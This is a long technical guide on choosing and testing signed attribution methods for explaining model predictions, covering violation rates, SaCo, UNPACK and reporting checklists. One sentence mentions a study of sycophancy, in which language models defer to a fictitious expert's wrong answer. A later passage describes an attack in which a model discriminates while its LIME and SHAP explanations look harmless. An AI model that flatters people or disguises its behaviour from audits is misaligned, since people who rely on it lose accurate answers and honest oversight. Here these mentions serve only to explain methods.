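A developer who wants to shorten a long prompt only needs a ranking of its passages by importance. Someone who asks why a model rejected a loan application needs to know which entries counted against the applicant. A method whose weights are never negative can't show this, however well it ranks the inputs.

For a language model, the user also has to decide which score the sign refers to. Suppose the model continues a sentence with "Alice", and an earlier word raises the score of "Alice" by 1 and the score of "Bob" by 2. The word supports "Alice" when that score is considered alone, but it favors "Bob" when the two are compared. A contrastive explanation explains the score of "Alice" minus the score of "Bob", so it gives the word a weight of −1.

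### Computing costs

Leave-one-out is the most direct way to get signs, because each weight is a measured change in confidence. But its cost grows with the length of the input. For an input of 300 tokens, the methods need roughly these numbers of passes through the model:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1 | 0 |
| Attention × gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
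| Leave-one-out | 301 | 0 |

A backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes one to two times as much computation as a forward pass, which computes the prediction. Leave-one-out therefore takes two to three times as much computation as integrated gradients, and at least 100 times as much as attention × gradient, but its runs are independent, so a user can process many together. Removing whole sentences instead of single tokens requires fewer runs, only 16 if the 300 tokens form 15 sentences.

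Memory can matter more than time, since a backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer. Basu and Chakraborty left integrated gradients out of their tests on models with 7 billion or more parameters for this reason. Users who can reach a model only through a provider's interface normally can't see its attention weights or gradients. They can still remove inputs and measure the effect if the interface returns probabilities.

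Measured speeds don't follow the number of passes exactly. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) timed 13 methods on BERT. Raw attention explained 19 texts per second, generic attention attribution 2.8, integrated gradients 0.20 and LIME 0.12. Integrated gradients took about 14 times as long per text as generic attention attribution.

The extra computation for leave-one-out improves only one kind of accuracy. Madsen and colleagues, the developers of Steerling-8B, argue that gradient methods fail their agreement condition because sensitivity to tiny changes does not match the effect of the larger changes people care about. They also argue that removal methods fail the validity condition, so inputs unfamiliar to the model can still distort leave-one-out results.

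### One attention layer over an encoder

Attention × gradient is the first method to try for LSTM and CNN classifiers with a single attention layer. In Liu and colleagues' study, it had the lowest average violation rate on these models, about 7%.

Integrated gradients is the alternative, with an average violation rate of about 10%, though the rate varied widely between models. It can be worth the extra computation because it assigns weights to the original words instead of the encoder's mixed outputs. Raw attention, with a violation rate of about 31%, is the method to avoid if the direction of an input's effect matters.

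These models are usually small. A user who needs signs for a few hundred predictions can probably afford leave-one-out and skip the approximation.

### Encoder and vision-language transformers

Generic attention attribution is the first method to try for finding the inputs that support a prediction. On VisualBERT and LXMERT, it had the lowest violation rate of the nine methods, at 21%. Its standard version can't mark inputs that suppress a prediction, so attention × gradient, at 29%, is a better starting point for users who need negative weights. Input × gradient is the method to avoid because its violation rate was 50%.

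These rates come from questions about images. For text-only encoders such as BERT, the available comparisons are about ranking, and they don't agree. Basu and Chakraborty compared four methods on BERT by sufficiency, here the share of the model's score that survives when it receives only the selected tokens:

| Dataset | LIME | Integrated gradients | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
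| IMDB (long film reviews) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The ranking of methods almost reverses between short and long reviews. LIME's 0.62 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 11% of its explanations on SST-2 beat random tokens by a statistically significant margin, compared with 57% for the gradient on IMDB. Part of this gap may arise because a short sentence has few different sets of tokens to compare against.

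Among relevance-propagation methods, You and colleagues' tests on BERT favour CP-LRP over AttnLRP for short reviews and show hardly any difference for long ones.

### Vision transformers

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten explanation methods on image classifiers with a new metric, SaCo. SaCo sorts the pixels by explanation weight and divides them into equal groups, usually ten groups in total. It then replaces one group at a time with the image's average value and measures the fall in the classifier's confidence.

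SaCo checks, for every pair of groups, whether the one with more weight causes at least as large a fall. If it does, SaCo adds the difference between the two weights to the score, and otherwise subtracts it. It then divides the total by the sum of all the differences, which gives a result between −1 and 1. Random weights score about 0.

Suppose three groups have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and replacing them lowers the confidence by 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. The first group ranks correctly against both others, which adds the differences in weight, 0.3 and 0.5. The other two groups are in the wrong order, which subtracts their difference of 0.2, so the score is 0.6. If replacing the first group raised the confidence by 0.20 instead, all three pairs would be in the wrong order and the score would be −1. SaCo can therefore detect a sign error that cumulative-removal metrics easily hide.

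The score misses some sign errors because it compares only the order of the effects. If the confidence rose by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for the same three groups, the score would be a perfect 1, even though every group suppressed the prediction.

Wu and colleagues used SaCo to find out which parts of an attention-based method help. These are the averages for three vision transformers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs:

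| Explanation | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Gradients and aggregation over layers both helped, and gradients helped more. Generic attention attribution, which uses both, scored highest of the ten methods and is the first candidate here too.

Its lead depends on the number of groups. With 20 groups instead of 10, its score fell to 0.365, almost the same as the 0.362 for AttCAT, a method that combines attention weights with gradients of the tokens' vectors. AttCAT scored the same with 10 groups as with 20, so it is a good alternative when the user needs a fine-grained map.

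On photographs, standard relevance propagation scored only 0.01 with ten groups and the conservative rule from *XAI for Transformers* scored 0.02. Both scores are close to random, so neither method is a good choice for photographs. However, CP-LRP, which is based on the conservative rule, did best in You and colleagues' comparison with leave-one-out effects on BERT, so good results on short texts may not carry over to photographs.

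The older metrics would have led to different choices of method. Integrated gradients ranked first on three metrics that remove the highest-weighted pixels first, but last on one that removes the lowest-weighted pixels first. Random maps outscored some recent methods. In one example, removing 30% of the pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 with each of two explanation methods and with a random removal order.

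Leave-one-out is also a practical way to find the direction of an input's effect in image models. These models divide an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 pixel image has 196 patches and needs 197 runs.

### Decoder language models

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) propose a signed method, UNPACK. It fixes the attention weights and neuron activations at their values from the actual run. The predicted token's score then becomes a sum of contributions from the model's components, which UNPACK traces back through the layers to the input tokens. Values get positive credit if they push towards the output and negative credit if they push against it.

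As in relevance propagation, the shares become unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. UNPACK prevents this by always dividing by at least 80% of the sum of the absolute contributions. If two branches contribute 1,000 and −999, UNPACK gives them shares of about 0.6 and −0.6, whereas transformer attention attribution gives both about 0.5. UNPACK keeps the opposing sign, but the shares no longer add up to one.

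Chen and colleagues tested the ranking on 300 sentences with GPT-2 Small. They set the tokens' vectors to zero, once starting with the most relevant tokens and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting probability curves.

| Method | Area between curves | Sentences with a positive area | Copying credit lost to suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% | 109% |
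| Information flow routes | 0.084 | 99% | Undefined |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% | 89% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% | 67% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% | – |

Information flow routes never returns negative weights and produces the same map for every possible next token, yet it did practically as well as UNPACK on this test. A good result on the test is therefore no evidence that a method's signs are right.

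The last column comes from a test of whether the methods detect suppression. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Alice". The second "Bob" both raises and lowers the score of "Bob", because some heads copy the name to the output while others detect the repetition and suppress the name. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues also used prompts with three different names, which have no repetition to trigger the suppression.

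With AttnLRP, the third name in these prompts received 54.5% of the total positive credit for predicting itself and −4.3% for predicting an unrelated name. The difference, 58.8 points, is the credit due to copying. When the name was a repetition, it received only 2.1% for predicting itself. That is a drop of 52.4 points, or 89% of the copying credit. For UNPACK, the drop is more than 100% because the repeated name received even less credit than a name in that position received for predicting an unrelated name.

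All three signed methods detected the suppression, but none gave the second "Bob" a negative weight in GPT-2. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, UNPACK always gave the second mention less credit than the first, and in three of the models the second mention's credit was negative. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for this comparison, so a higher percentage doesn't mean a better method. They also warn that credit differs from causal effect, since components in the lowest layer got high credit on every prompt, whatever the task.

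UNPACK is still a reasonable first candidate for signed maps of GPT-2 and Pythia models, with AttnLRP as the alternative. UNPACK needs one forward pass and no gradients, but the preparation it requires grows with the square of the number of layers. For newer models, *GIM* (2025) offers a modified gradient method, tests it on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and reports better faithfulness than existing methods.

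*GIM* addresses a form of the redundancy problem that its developers call attention self-repair. Suppose two similar words each have an attention weight of 0.45 and a projected value of 2, and a third word has a weight of 0.10 and a value of 0. The score is 1.8. Deleting one of the similar words lowers the score only to 1.64, because the other's weight rises to 0.82, but deleting both lowers it to 0. Leave-one-out and ordinary gradients therefore underestimate the effect of both words.

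The plain gradient is a poor default. In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests on English texts, it did worse than picking tokens at random in 14 of 28 settings.

### The conflict over gradients

The 2022 and 2026 studies tested different methods under the name "gradient", which partly explains why gradients greatly reduced sign errors in the first but often did worse than chance in the second. In Liu and colleagues' 2022 study, the methods that did well multiplied gradients by attention weights, while input × gradient did poorly on transformers. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference. Adding gradients to last-layer attention doubled its score to 0.38, but integrated gradients, which leaves attention out, scored only 0.16.

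Basu and Chakraborty tested gradients without attention and gave no formula, so it is unclear whether their weights had signs. Their poor results are weak evidence about attention × gradient, which they didn't test.

The models differ too. Liu and colleagues studied models trained for each task, whereas Basu and Chakraborty prompted general language models, some of which did the task badly. With the standard prompts, GPT-2 classified 52% of the film reviews correctly (two classes) and 31% of the inference examples (three classes), about as many as random guessing would. If a model's answer hardly depends on the meaning of the text, an explanation that ignores the meaningful words may be more accurate than it seems.

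Finally, the two tests measure different things. Suppose an explanation gives its largest weight, a positive one, to "a" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", and removing "a" lowers the confidence by 0.001. The weight passes the violation test because its sign is correct. But a model that receives only "a" has no information about the sentiment, so the explanation does worse than random tokens. An explanation can also select the right words and beat random tokens while giving those words the wrong signs.

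Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and the published results don't show which one does. A direct test would apply attention × gradient and the plain gradient to the same decoder and the same texts, and measure violation rates and win rates.

The ranking is different again for translation models. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed explanation maps into the attention layers of a smaller student model and measured how much its translations improved. The most helpful maps came from attention, value zeroing (which measures the effect of setting a token's value vector to zero), and a gradient method that works on a layer's activations. Integrated gradients and input × gradient helped less.

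This setup probably favours maps that resemble attention, because the student used them as attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also found that the student was helped most by the maps that a separate transformer could reproduce most accurately. A map's usefulness to the student may therefore depend on how easy it is to learn as well as how faithful it is.

Even changing the prompt can reverse the ranking of methods. On natural language inference with GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 63.7% and the gradient 14.7% with one prompt. With another prompt, the gradient was slightly ahead, at 68.6% to 65.9%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend attention for this task, but the gradient did better for Llama 3.1. A ranking from another model can suggest which methods to try first, but they still need to be tested on the model in use.

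### Agreement with people is the wrong criterion

A method whose highlights match the words people would give as reasons can still fail to show suppression. Mihaila's ExpNet, for example, is a small network that learns to predict these human rationales. For each token, it takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, covering both directions between the token and the classification token in each of 12 heads. It returns an importance score between 0 and 1, so it can't mark a token as suppressing the prediction.

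The training rationales for hate speech came from people, while a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote those for film reviews and grammar. Mihaila tested ExpNet on each task after training it on the other two. It matched human rationales better than any existing method:

| Task | ExpNet (F1) | Best existing method (F1) | Random marking (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
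| Grammar | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Hate speech | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

On the grammar task, marking tokens at random beat every existing method. The comparison required those methods to mark 15 tokens per sentence, which was usually nearly every word, but set no minimum for ExpNet. Part of ExpNet's lead on this task comes from that difference.

More importantly, none of these scores measure whether BERT used the highlighted words. ExpNet receives neither BERT's prediction nor any measure of what changes it. Suppose a classifier has learned to treat any mention of a certain ethnic group as hate speech, and a post contains both the group's name and a slur. Annotators mark the slur. If ExpNet has learned to match the annotators, it highlights the slur too, so the developer doesn't discover the fault.

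Agreement with people measures plausibility instead of faithfulness, so it doesn't solve the problems with removal tests, which create unfamiliar inputs and lack a ground truth. Mihaila cites those problems in arguing that human agreement is the more principled standard for high-stakes uses. Human agreement also discards the sign of a word's effect, because annotators mark only the words that justify a label, and the comparison excludes negative weights before it selects each method's top words.

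How closely an explanation agrees with human rationales can be unrelated to how often it beats random tokens. Basu and Chakraborty compared explanations of three language models with human rationales for natural language inference. For both attention and gradients, the correlation between overlap with the human rationales and win rate against random tokens was between −0.02 and 0.03.

### Where to start

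The candidates below are starting points for testing on the user's own model and data.

| Situation | First candidate | Can it mark suppression? | Alternative | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer over an encoder | Attention × gradient | Yes | Integrated gradients | Raw attention |
| Encoder or vision-language transformer | Generic attention attribution | Not in its standard form | Attention × gradient, if direction matters | Input × gradient |
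| Vision transformer | Generic attention attribution | Not in its standard form | AttCAT | Standard relevance propagation |
| Decoder language model | UNPACK for GPT-2 and Pythia, *GIM* for newer models | UNPACK can; check *GIM*'s output | AttnLRP | Plain gradient |
| Any model, if direction matters and one run per input is affordable | Leave-one-out | Yes | Removing whole sentences or image regions | Any method without negative weights |

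## What should be checked before relying on an explanation?

The direction of an input's effect may not carry over from one model to another. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), researchers removed single sentences from prompts with yes/no questions and compared how language models responded. For a representative pair of models, the sizes of the internal responses matched closely (r² = 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), but their directions relative to the output did not (r² = 0.20). Users therefore have to test the signs on their own model and data:

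1. Write down the claim that the explanation will support.
2. Find out whether the explanation weights can be negative, and whether any later step discards the negative ones.
3. Run the violation test on held-out examples with at least two replacement functions.
4. Run random weights through the same test.
5. Set aside effects too small to have a meaningful sign, and report their share.
6. Break the results down by class, input length and whether the prediction was right.
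7. For a single prediction with serious consequences, remove the highlighted input and see what happens.

### The claim and the sign

An explanation is easier to test if it names the output, the input and the direction of the effect. For example, "The model rejected this application because of the missed payments" can be restated as "Removing the entry on missed payments lowers the model's probability of rejection." The restatement specifies the whole entry because removing only one of its tokens could have a different effect.

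The sign of an effect also depends on which class's probability is measured. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which studies a dementia-detection model, measures every effect on the probability of dementia. Masking words with positive weights should lower that probability, and restoring them should raise it. If the model classifies someone as healthy, a positive weight therefore marks a word that counted against the prediction. The violation test uses the predicted class instead. Either convention works as long as the weight and the measured effect refer to the same class.

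A method that never gives negative weights can't support a claim about whether an input raises or lowers the model's output. A user can check for this by finding the smallest weight over a few hundred examples. If it isn't below zero, the code probably takes an absolute value or a vector length, or sets negative values to zero. The display can also hide the sign, for example by giving −0.4 and 0.4 the same colour. If there are two classes, the user can also explain the model's confidence in the other class, which should reverse every sign.

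Discarding negative weights can also distort a summary. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts in which a fictitious expert endorses a wrong answer. It measured the share of positive weight on the text about the expert and on the question. Suppose the expert text has positive weights totaling 3 and negative weights totaling −2.8, while the question has 1 and −0.2. The expert text then has 75% of the positive weight but only 20% of the net weight (0.2 out of 1.0). Using only positive weights is reasonable because net shares become unstable when the total is close to zero, but having 75% of the positive weight doesn't mean having 75% of the influence.

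A word's positive and negative weights can also cancel out when averaged over many texts, so *Behind the [MASK]* computes the average absolute weight as well as the average signed weight.

### Running the test with controls

The held-out examples should be a random sample of the data the model will process in use. If someone tries six explanation methods on one sample and keeps the best, that method's violation rate on the sample will probably be a little lower than its true rate, so the final figure should come from fresh examples.

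Replacement functions can give different results, so the user should record the results for each one separately. Suppose that in a sample of 500 reviews, an explanation has 90 violations with deletion and 110 with mask tokens, and that 60 reviews are in both groups. Then the explanation passes under both functions for 72% of the reviews, fails under only one for 16%, and fails under both for 12%, which are the most credible sign errors.

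Random weights provide a baseline for judging a method's violation rate. A rate of 20% is good if random weights fail in 45% of examples, but barely an improvement if they fail in 22%. If the method's weights are all positive, the random weights should be too.

A signed method also needs a harder comparison, against a version that chooses the same top-weighted input but always treats its weight as positive. If this version fails in 9% of examples and the original in 8%, the method's signs add almost nothing. The original's low failure rate comes from choosing inputs that usually support the prediction.

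Neither comparison shows whether the test can recognise a correct sign. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that a poor result can mean either that the explanation is unfaithful or that the test can't detect faithfulness. To tell these apart, the researchers take sentences with exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words, because a second one would still carry the sentiment after the first was deleted. They then delete that word. Deleting a positive word should make the model's output less positive.

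The same check works for the violation test. If deleting the only positive word makes the model more confident in the "positive" label for 30% of sentences, the user should investigate before concluding that the explanation is wrong. The deletion itself may be disrupting the model's prediction, or the model may not treat those words as positive, as with "great" in "hardly great".

### Setting aside small effects

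The minimum size for ΔC should depend on the claim, not the results. If a change in confidence of less than 0.01 would never matter, 0.01 is a reasonable minimum. Repeating the calculation with 0.005 and 0.02 shows whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

In the sample of 500 reviews, deletion produced 90 violations, a rate of 18%. Suppose ΔC is below the minimum of 0.01 in 120 of the reviews, and that these include 56 of the violations. The other 380 reviews have 34 violations, so the rate among effects of meaningful size is 8.9%. The report should also include the share of reviews below the minimum, which is 24% here. If that share were 60%, the method would give its largest weight to something unimportant more often than not, and a low violation rate among the rest would be little reason to rely on it.

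Requiring a minimum change in confidence can exclude real effects when a model is nearly certain of its predictions. A fall of only 0.001, from 0.999 to 0.998, roughly halves the odds from 999:1 to 499:1. Measuring the difference between the class scores before the softmax avoids this problem.

### How many examples?

A violation rate from a sample is an estimate. For a rate *p* from *n* examples, the usual 95% interval is approximately:

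p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 40 violations in 200 examples, the rate is 20% and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/200) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 14.5% and 25.5%. With 200 violations in 1,000 examples, the margin is about 2.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. Running three replacement functions on the same 200 examples doesn't give the precision of 600 separate examples, because the results for each example are related.

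The formula fails for very low violation rates. With no violations in 100 examples, it gives a margin of zero, but a method with a true violation rate of 3% would show no violations in a sample that size about 5% of the time. The interval also covers only random sampling error, not errors from unfamiliar inputs or redundant evidence, which remain however many examples are tested.

A comparison of two methods should use the same examples for both, because some examples are difficult for either method. Suppose that on 400 reviews, methods A and B both fail on 50, only A fails on 30, and only B fails on 10. A's failure rate is 20% and B's is 15%. If these rates came from two separate samples of 400, the margin of error for the 5-point difference would be about 5.2 points, so the methods might be equally good. When both methods run on the same reviews, the 50 shared failures cancel out, and the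 difference depends only on the 40 reviews where one method fails and the other doesn't. The margin of error falls to about 3.1 points, which is small enough to conclude that B is better.

The two methods may give their largest weights to different words, so a minimum size for ΔC could exclude different reviews for each method. To keep the comparison fair, the user can keep every review and count a ΔC below the minimum as "too small", a third outcome alongside "correct" and "violation".

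### Where the errors are

An overall failure rate can hide a group of predictions for which the explanations are much worse. If a method fails on 8% of 900 correct predictions and 35% of 100 wrong ones, its overall failure rate is 10.7%, but a developer who mostly looks at explanations of mistakes would see a rate close to 35%. A higher rate for mistakes is plausible because an input that the model gets wrong often contains evidence for the right class, which suppresses the model's prediction.

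*Tracing the Evidence* reports results separately for right and wrong answers, but only for importance, not for signs. Its insertion score measures how quickly the probability of the answer rises as inputs are added back in order of importance. On one benchmark of image questions, the best method scored 0.603 for right answers and 0.591 for wrong ones, while attention rollout scored 0.541 and 0.531. So wrong predictions don't necessarily have worse explanations of importance, but whether the same is true of signs would need to be tested.

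The results are worth breaking down by text length, because long texts tend to contain more redundant evidence, and by class, because a model may rely on different words for each. But a sample of 1,000 spread evenly over 20 classes has only 50 examples per class, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points at a rate of 20%. Even if all 20 classes have the same true rate, one will probably look unusual by chance, so a suspicious class needs more examples before anyone draws a conclusion.

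### What violation rate is tolerable?

There seems to be no accepted threshold for how often an explanation method can get the sign wrong. Liu and colleagues say only that a faithful method should have as few of these violations as possible. The tolerable rate therefore depends on what happens when a sign is wrong and whether anyone would notice.

For debugging, a method that gives the top-weighted input the wrong sign in 20% of explanations may be acceptable if random weights do much worse, because the explanations only have to suggest what to test. A developer who reads 50 explanations will see about 10 with this error. If 35 of the 50 suggest that the model relies on the restaurant's location, the developer can remove the location from many reviews and measure the effect.

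The same error rate is hard to defend for decisions about people. Suppose a lender tells each of 1,000 rejected applicants the main reason for the decision. Even at the 7% error rate that the best method averaged on simpler models in 2022, about 70 of them would get a reason with the wrong sign, and they would have no way to know. The lender can instead use leave-one-out for each applicant, which takes 41 runs of the model for a form with 40 entries.

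### A single consequential prediction

To check one prediction, the user removes the highlighted input in at least two ways and compares the confidences. The user can also substitute an ordinary value, such as a typical applicant's payment history, so that the altered form still looks like a real one. If nothing changes, the user then removes related entries together, since a low credit score may supply the same evidence as the missed payments.

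A sentence stating the result can replace the heatmap, for example "Without the entry on missed payments, the model's probability of rejection falls from 0.81 to 0.66." This describes how the model responds and doesn't show that missed payments cause people to default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists stronger claims from applied papers, such as that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's weight. Explanation methods don't support such claims without further assumptions.

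### A check on drug predictions

*3DICE* (Liu, Le and Chua, July 2026) shows how much a simple control can add. The paper presents a model that predicts whether a drug interacts with a protein. The model's attention layer assigns weights to the drug's atoms and the protein's residues (the amino acids it is made of). To test these weights, Liu, Le and Chua masked atoms or residues in order of decreasing attention and compared the effect with that of masking in random order. They measured the score for "interacts" minus the score for "does not interact" on 512 positive and 512 negative drug–protein pairs.

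For positive pairs, masking the most attended parts of the drug or the protein lowered this difference more than random masking did. For negative pairs, masking the most attended residues raised it faster than random masking did, but the masking order made little difference for the drug's atoms. So on average, the most attended residues pushed the model towards predicting an interaction in positive pairs and away from predicting one in negative pairs.

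The random order is needed for comparison because the model's output may drift towards a default value as more of a protein is removed. This drift would lower a high score and raise a low one whatever the order, so only the difference between the results for the two orders is evidence about attention.

Liu, Le and Chua compared the attention maps of a positive and a negative pair and found that similar protein regions stood out in both. They conclude that attention marks residues that inform the decision, while later layers determine whether those residues count for or against binding. A chemist who took every highlight as evidence for binding would therefore misread the maps of negative pairs.

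This is still less than the full procedure, because the curves don't test the signs in individual predictions. The study also gives a reason to check a prediction before its explanation. When the researchers generated 20 alternative 3D shapes for each drug by changing only a random seed, 5.45% of the predictions flipped, and explaining one version of such a prediction is of little use.

### Agreement between methods

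Explanation methods can agree for reasons other than faithfulness, so agreement among several of them is not a good reason to skip the test. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared attention with five other methods on five text datasets. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

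On short film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares activations with a reference, had a τ of 0.87 for an LSTM model. For DistilBERT, a small transformer, τ was 0.05, so the two methods ordered barely more than half of the pairs the same way. The highest agreement for DistilBERT was between methods that share much of their calculation, such as DeepLIFT and a version of SHAP based on it. Agreement between such similar methods is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because they can make the same mistake, as raw attention and attention × input norm do with the mixed Yelp review.

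A disagreement between two methods doesn't show which is wrong, or even that either is. Sarpong and Commey note that changing the baseline of integrated gradients from zero to an average can reverse the signs of most features on the same input. They recommend checking that both methods explain the same output in the same units, then comparing their baselines and how they treat missing features, and then measuring their approximation errors. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks. Removing the disputed input is a quicker way to settle a disagreement about a sign.

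### A convincing appearance

Neely and colleagues suggest instead checking whether explanations match human intuition for the task. But people can miss disagreements between explanations when they compare them by eye. In the paper's own example, the heatmaps of six methods for one film review look roughly alike, although the average τ between them is 0.01. A match with intuition would also show only that an explanation is plausible.

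Checking an explanation against expert knowledge has the same limit. For the painkiller celecoxib and its target protein, the 3DICE model's attention peaked near a residue that earlier crystal studies had linked to the drug. But it missed another known contact, and the match doesn't show whether the residue raised or lowered the model's prediction.

Someone can also deliberately make a misleading explanation look convincing. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real data while its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. The attack works because LIME and SHAP query the model with unrealistic inputs, and the model can behave differently on those. A removal test that uses equally unrealistic inputs would also be vulnerable, which is another reason to include a replacement function that produces realistic inputs.

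### Negative scores

A method that returns negative weights can show that an input suppresses an output, but those weights may be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues computed integrated gradients for 2.44 million tokens from 25,650 responses by five language models with 8 billion parameters. About half of the tokens had negative scores, as would be expected if the signs were random. The most negative tokens were mostly punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". For every model, the 25 most negative tokens included no meaningful words about the expert or the question.

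Nguyen and colleagues interpret a negative score to mean that a token works against the model's answer, but they do not report testing this by removing such tokens. The scores could be correct, since a comma's vector can carry information about the words before it. They could instead result from the baseline, or from the way integrated gradients changes all the tokens together. Removing the most negative tokens one at a time would help distinguish these possibilities, because the model's confidence in its answer should rise if the scores are right.

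The top of the ranking can be just as uninformative. The first token of the prompt had the highest score in 37.4% of responses for one Llama model, but in only 0.1% for another. For the first model, the violation test would often be applied to an opening word such as "The". Listing the most common top-weighted tokens takes a minute and reveals this problem before anyone interprets the violation rate.

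### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items, which they offer as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. For attention × gradient on the 500 reviews, a report might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | LSTM classifier with one attention layer; confidence in the predicted class |
| Input units and display | Words; signed weights with nothing clipped; red for support, blue for suppression |
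| Reference point | An attention weight of zero |
| Meaning of "absent" | Deletion and mask tokens, reported separately |
| Path or sampling | None; one gradient at the actual input |
| Mathematical guarantees | Weights need not add up to the confidence |
| Approximation and randomness | No sampling in the method; random seed for choosing the reviews |
| Sanity check | Whether the weights change when the model's parameters are randomised |
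| Faithfulness and stability | Violation rates, and how much the weights change after small changes to the input |
| Known weaknesses | Long reviews repeat their verdict, so removing one word can understate its effect |

The second item covers whether the weights are signed, absolute or clipped, which readers need to know before they can interpret a colour. The ninth requires at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. A study could use comprehensiveness as its faithfulness measure, but comprehensiveness can hide a sign error, so any claim about direction also needs the violation test. A study can report the result of that test in a few sentences: "With deletion, the top-weighted word had the wrong sign in 34 of 380 reviews (8.9%, 95% interval 6.1 to 11.8%). In another 120 reviews, removing the word changed the confidence by less than 0.01. Random positive weights failed in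 41% of reviews with a larger change."
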